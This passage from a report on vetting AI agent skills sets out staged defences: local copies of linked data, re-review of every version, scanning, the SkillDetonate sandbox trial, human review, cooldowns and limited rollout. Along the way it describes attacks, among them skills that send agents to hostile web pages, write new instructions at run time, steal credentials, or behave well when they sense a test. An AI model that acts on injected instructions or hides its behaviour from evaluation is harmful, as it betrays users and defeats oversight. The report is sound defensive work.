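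The safest fix is to copy the table into the skill's folder and remove the link. The hash and signature then cover the rates, and a scanner reads them with the rest of the skill. When the rates change, perhaps once a year, the publisher releases a new version and the reviewer compares the old and new tables. If AIR's skill had included its setup guide, AIR would have had to change the skill itself to deliver the attack.

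The company could also use the network limits that confinement provides to block the address. The skill would then need to get the rates from somewhere else, and the block would have to cover the agent's own web tools as well as any commands it runs.

If the rate has to come from the live page, a small script can fetch it and pass on only a number within a sensible range. An attacker could still falsify the rate, and employees might then claim too much or too little. But the attacker couldn't give the agent instructions, because the model never sees the rest of the page. For a page that should never change, the script could compare its hash with one stored in the skill, though this check fails on any page that shows the date or an advertisement. In both cases a program has to do the checking, since a model that has already read the page may have been influenced by it.

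Rescanning linked pages every day would help, but a change could go unnoticed for up to a day, and the scanner may not receive the same page as the agent. None of these fixes suits a skill meant to read whatever pages the user needs, such as a research assistant. With such a skill, the company has to limit what the agent can do after reading a hostile page.

### Reviewing every new version

Software can require a new review of each changed version by storing a hash of the approved files and refusing to load any others until somebody approves them. Anthropic's scanning for organisations already applies much the same rule to skills that users upload or edit. The reviewer should also record the package versions, outside addresses and publisher identity that the approval relied on, because a change in any of them can make the approval out of date without changing the hash.

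The rule has to cover even tiny edits, because nobody knows that a change is unimportant until someone has looked at it, and one altered sentence in SKILL.md can matter more than a rewritten script. Tenable requires a new review of some listings on its CyberAgents Exchange only after a "material change", so somebody still has to decide which changes are material.

A company with a short list of plugins can manage to review every update. A list of 50 might produce 600 updates a year, which would take about 150 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A public registry has far more to review. The ClawHub snapshot of 31 May drew on 187,423 source records, of which only 67,478 were current skills. If most of the other 120,000 records are older versions, reviewing each for ten minutes would have added about 20,000 hours to the 11,200 needed for the current ones. Reading only the changes might take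 three minutes per version, or 6,000 hours in total, but the reviewer can then miss how a new line combines with existing text.

Scanning every new version takes little effort, and a scanner can also compare versions. For example, it could send an update to a person only if the new version contacts a new address, runs a new command or installs a new package. Changes to the wording of SKILL.md are harder to sort this way, because a sentence can change what the agent does without adding an address, command or package.

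Pinned skills can fall behind on security fixes if nobody checks for updates. GitHub's installer skips pinned skills when it updates the others. ClawHub's does the same but prints a list of the skills it skipped, which at least reminds the user to check them.

Some organisations might wait a few days before accepting any update, hoping that somebody else finds any problem first. The Paperclip campaign shows that this depends on who is looking. Outside researchers spotted the attacker's two Python packages within two hours of publication, so waiting a day would have been enough. But the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, so a company that waited a week would still have installed them. A delay also doesn't protect against a changed web page, which arrives without an update.

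Reviewers can check security fixes first. That shortens the time people spend running a flawed version, but it also gives attackers a reason to label a malicious update as a security fix.

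## Approval in stages

In staged approval, an organisation admits a dependency in steps, each with its own check and its own limit on access, and can stop at any step. The checks that need the fewest resources come first, so that fewer dependencies reach the more demanding ones. Published tests cover one or two stages at a time, and nobody has measured how well the whole sequence works.

| Stage | What it catches | What passes | What it costs |
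|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unreadable formats | Attacks in files that no scanner can read | Attacks in ordinary text and scripts | Some honest tools |
| Scan | Known malware and familiar patterns | Attacks tuned against the scanner | Seconds per skill, and false alarms |
| Sandbox trial | Theft or tampering during the run | Attacks that the trial doesn't set off | Two or three minutes of computing per skill |
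| Human decision | Tools nobody needs, and access that doesn't fit the purpose | Believable lies, and anything the person never reads | Ten minutes or more per skill |
| Waiting period | Malicious releases that somebody reports quickly | Attacks that stay hidden for longer | Days of delay |
| Limited use | Harm that appears only in real work | Rare or targeted attacks | Some risk for a small group, and someone's time to watch |
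| Wider use | Problems that come to light later | Misuse of access that the skill needs | Records, monitoring and a way to remove the skill |

### Refusal and scan

Software can handle the first two stages alone, though an organisation may want to allow exceptions for legitimate tools that need unreadable files. Ji and colleagues would keep static scanning as a quick first filter, but wouldn't treat a pass as a reason to trust an extension.

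A scanner at this stage should reject a skill only on near-certain evidence, such as a match with known malware. It can pass its other findings on to the later stages. The scanner also shouldn't choose which skills get a sandbox trial, because attacks it missed would then never run in the sandbox. Giving 10,000 skills a trial of two and a half minutes each takes about 425 hours of computing, or under two days on ten machines.

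### A sandbox trial with SkillDetonate

Ji and colleagues at HKUST built SkillDetonate, a sandbox trial for skills. An agent uses the skill inside an isolated container while the system records the files that programs open, the other programs they start and the addresses they contact. The system bases its verdict on those records, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

SkillDetonate controls what each program gets when it opens a file. The skill's own files open normally. If a program opens a file listed as sensitive, such as login keys, it receives a unique label instead of the contents, so the trial never exposes a real secret. All other files appear not to exist.

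The system then follows the label. Suppose a script opens the password file and writes its contents to a temporary file, and a different program sends that file to a server. SkillDetonate marks every file the script writes after opening the password file and follows those files to the program that sends them. Because it tracks which program touched which file, it still detects the theft if the script changes the form of the data. If the agent reads the password file itself, the label enters its conversation, and any later command that contains the label must have used data from that file.

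The verdict comes from checking these records against two rules. First, marked data must not reach an outside address unless it is on an approved list. Second, once the agent has read the skill, programs may write only to approved folders and may not install or run software from an untrusted source.

Some skills write new instructions for the agent while they run, so a scanner can't read them beforehand. When a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate has the same agent carry it out as if it had come with the skill. Without this step, detection fell from 95 to 30 per cent on the test skills that depended on it. Following the labels mainly prevents false alarms, which rose from 2 to 16 per cent without it.

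Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and in two disguised forms, and on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, the collection by Guo and colleagues. They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with the same agent simply asked whether the skill was malicious:

| Check | Benchmark attacks, average of three forms | Real skills, original | Real skills, first disguise | Real skills, second disguise | False alarms | Time per skill |
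|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 96.7% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 s |
| The same agent, asked for its opinion | 62.0% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 s |
| Cisco's scanner | 31.1% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 s |

SkillDetonate's detection rate hardly changed when the skills were disguised, and it averaged 87 per cent on the real ones. On undisguised real skills, it did only slightly better than asking the agent. The same team designed the disguises and the detector, but SkillDetonate also caught 89 per cent of benchmark attacks altered with someone else's method. Nobody has yet published attacks adapted to SkillDetonate.

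The 87 per cent figure excludes the 81 real skills whose attacks the researchers couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. A registry would have to decide on those too. If the trial missed them all, its detection rate on the original skills would be about 78 per cent.

The false alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on about three alarms among 150 harmless test items. These were apparently 50 skills in three forms each, and none came from a registry's ordinary listings. A harmless research skill that reads its user's access key from a listed file and sends it to the right database would break the first rule unless somebody had already approved the database's address.

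Most of the misses on real skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. In other cases the attack needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an access key or an account. A few trials ran past the 15-minute limit.

An agent's refusal during the trial doesn't reliably predict what will happen after approval, because users may run the skill with a less cautious agent. A skill may also behave well because it detects that it is in a test. Ji and colleagues suggest repeating the trial with different requests, imitating outside services, and training an agent to carry out every instruction it reads. For now, a clean trial is weak evidence that a skill is harmless. Truong-Le and colleagues say the same of their own sandbox, although the sandbox record improved their detector most.

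### What two checks miss together

If a scanner misses 10 per cent of attacks and a sandbox trial also misses 10 per cent, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect 1 per cent to get through. That is right only if the trial is no worse on the attacks that the scanner missed than on the rest. In general, the share that passes both is

m × c,

where m is the share that the first check misses and c is the share of those that the second check also misses. If the trial misses half of what the scanner missed, the result is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent. Among 100 malicious skills, that means five get in and not one. If each further check also missed half of what reached it, it would take four more after the scanner to bring the share below 1 per cent.

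On real skills, Cisco's scanner and SkillDetonate together can't miss more than the better of the two misses alone. They would therefore miss at most 1.4 per cent of the original skills, if Cisco's surprisingly high score there is right. They could miss up to 16 per cent of skills with the first disguise and 9.5 per cent with the second, and even if their misses were independent, those two figures would fall only to about 15 and 9 per cent. The scanner therefore adds a lot of protection against careless attackers but very little against those who have prepared for it.

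Two checks are most likely to miss different attacks when they use different evidence. A second scanner reads the same files as the first, while a trial records behaviour and a human reviewer may know who runs a server. An organisation can estimate c by running the second check on known malicious skills that the first check passed.

More checks also mean more false alarms if any one check can refuse a skill. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner and SkillDetonate together would flag between 11.3 and 13.3 per cent of harmless skills. For most skills, a flag should therefore lead to a human decision rather than an automatic refusal.

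### What the person reads

A person can read every skill that reaches this stage, or only those that a check has flagged or that ask for sensitive access. Package registries offer some evidence that reading only flagged items takes little work. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that its detector for malicious Python packages flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. Human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, and most of the other 31 were test uploads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that a different detector gave reviewers about two false alarms a day across 37 days of PyPI uploads.

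Neither figure measures how many malicious packages the detectors missed, because people didn't read the packages that weren't flagged. Skill detectors also produce far more false alarms than package detectors. If 1 per cent of 10,000 skills were malicious, the combined system of Truong-Le and colleagues would flag about 910 skills, which would take 152 hours to read at ten minutes each.

Adding skills that ask for sensitive access would take more of the reviewer's time, and how much more depends on what counts as sensitive. In the sample by Pandey and colleagues, 13 per cent of skills showed signs that they could access credentials. If that share held, the reviewer would have between 1,300 and 2,210 skills to read, depending on how many had already been flagged, which would take 217 to 368 hours. Including the 31 per cent that could send data over the network would bring the total to at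 least 517 hours. Including every skill that could run shell commands would mean reading at least half the registry, and reading all of it takes 1,667 hours.

The access test has to use what the files appear to do, because many skills declare less than they need. Even so, some attacks would never reach a person:

- A skill that changes figures or slips biased claims into a report needs no password and no network. Scanners are also weak here, as the tests by Guo and colleagues showed.
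- A skill may steer a coding agent towards software packages that the attacker has chosen. The skill itself asks for nothing unusual, and the harm comes from a package that the agent installs later.
- A skill may send the agent to a web page that is harmless during the review. AIR's test skill did this and passed several scanners. It would reach a person only if the rule also covered skills that link to outside addresses.

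A person who read every skill would have some chance of catching these, but a poor one in a queue of 10,000 where attacks are rare. Reading a random sample of the unflagged skills takes much less work, but it is better for measuring how many attacks the detector misses than for stopping them. If 15 malicious skills got past the detector and a reviewer read 2 per cent of the unflagged skills, the chance that the sample contained at least one of the 15 would be about 26 per cent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

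A company that needs only a few dozen skills can have people read them all. A large public registry has too many for that, so it should choose what triggers human review knowing which attacks those triggers will miss.

### Waiting periods

After approval, an organisation can still wait a few days before anyone installs the new version. Developers call this a cooldown, and package managers adopted it quickly after attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of popular packages. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The package manager pnpm waits one day by default, and npm and RubyGems let users set a period.

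Before Dependabot's default changed, few projects had set a delay themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories it studied that used the bot had done so. Seven days was the most common choice.

The attacks that prompted these changes were short. Santos-Grueiro (2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*) reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time is known. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

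Installing a new release immediately is dangerous. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a very widely used JavaScript package. *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) reports that the first victim's machine was infected after about 89 seconds. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that the attack was discovered roughly three hours after release. Datadog also found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

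These incidents make waiting look more effective than it is, because they involve popular packages that many people watch. *CHASE* (2026) describes a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. Even a two-week wait would not have stopped the malicious Paperclip skills. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay the harmful part until the waiting period is over.

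Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot exempts fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities from its waiting period, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by describing an update as urgent. A skill registry would need a similar public list of known flaws before it could safely offer the same exemption.

#### Does waiting depend on someone else getting hacked?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install works only because other people install first, get hacked and report it. If everybody waited three days, attacks might be discovered three days later.

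A commenter, woodruffw, presumably William Woodruff, whose blog posts popularised cooldowns, replied that waiting relies on security companies scanning new releases, not on victims (InfoQ, *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates*, 2026). Security companies can scan a release as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone has installed it, and they have a commercial reason to be first. Outside researchers spotted the Paperclip attacker's Python packages quickly, but a user with a slow login exposed the xz-utils backdoor. Santos-Grueiro's figures measure how long malicious releases stayed online, not who found them, so they don't show how well waiting would work if everyone did it.

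The argument for a waiting period is weaker for skills. If scanners find most of the problems, waiting mostly gives other scanners time to read the same files, and they may well miss what the first one missed. Waiting helps more when something new happens in the meantime, such as a rescan with updated rules, a longer sandbox trial or a report from the real owner of a copied name.

The free-rider essay proposes that the registry hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Scanners, volunteers and the package's maintainers can examine a release during that time, and users don't have to configure anything. The essay's author, who is building a service where agents share written instructions, thinks such a queue matters even more there. The queue would remove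 the free-riding, because nobody would be exposed first. But the registry would lose whatever warning those early users provide, and it would have to pay someone to decide which urgent releases can skip the queue.

### Publishing with a second confirmation

A registry can also make it harder for a thief to publish. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which puts a new version in a queue where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a separate device (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Adding a version to the queue doesn't need the second factor, so automated build systems can still do that part alone (InfoQ, *npm Staged Publishing Available*, 2026).

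In six of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents, the attacker had only a publishing token, which wouldn't have been enough to approve a queued release. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's registry account, and the outcome would have depended on whether they also had the second factor. He also counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through projects' own automated workflows. Staged publishing would have required a person to approve those versions before they became public, but this would have helped only if the person looked at them first. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, maintainers can approve several versions at once. This saves time but makes careless approval more likely.

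Confirmation doesn't help against a publisher who is malicious from the start. ClawHavoc's publishers uploaded their skills deliberately and would have confirmed every one.

Package managers can also refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones, but this can block security fixes. When Santos-Grueiro tried pnpm's optional version of this rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the failures. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, far fewer than a one-day wait would have kept out.

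### Limited use, then wider use

Limited use means giving the skill to a few people who know it is not yet fully approved. They use it for real tasks, with test accounts where possible and with confinement's limits on files, secrets and network access. Someone checks the records for addresses or files the skill has no reason to access. This can expose attacks the sandbox missed because it had no working account or realistic documents. It also partly answers the free-rider objection, since the first users have agreed to go first and have less to lose.

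How much a quiet probation proves depends on how often an attack would show itself. If it appears in a share q of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A trial of 100 uses has a 63 per cent chance of including an attack that appears on average once in 100 uses, but only a 10 per cent chance of including one that appears once in 1,000. An attack aimed at the finance department won't appear if only engineers take part in the trial. Choosing people from different departments may therefore be more useful than extending the trial by a week.

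An extension should be approved for more users before it is approved for more access. A PDF skill that worked for five people with access to one folder and no network can go to 500 people with the same restrictions. If it later needs network access, that requires a separate decision.

The organisation also needs a list of who has the skill and a way to remove it from their machines. It can't rely on a registry's removals, which may not reach other catalogues. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, sites that copy PyPI for faster downloads.

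Ji and colleagues suggest checking the skill's files against the approved hash before each run. This breaks skills that update themselves, which will annoy some users, but a skill that can rewrite itself after approval should have been rejected at an earlier stage. A new version goes back to the first stage.
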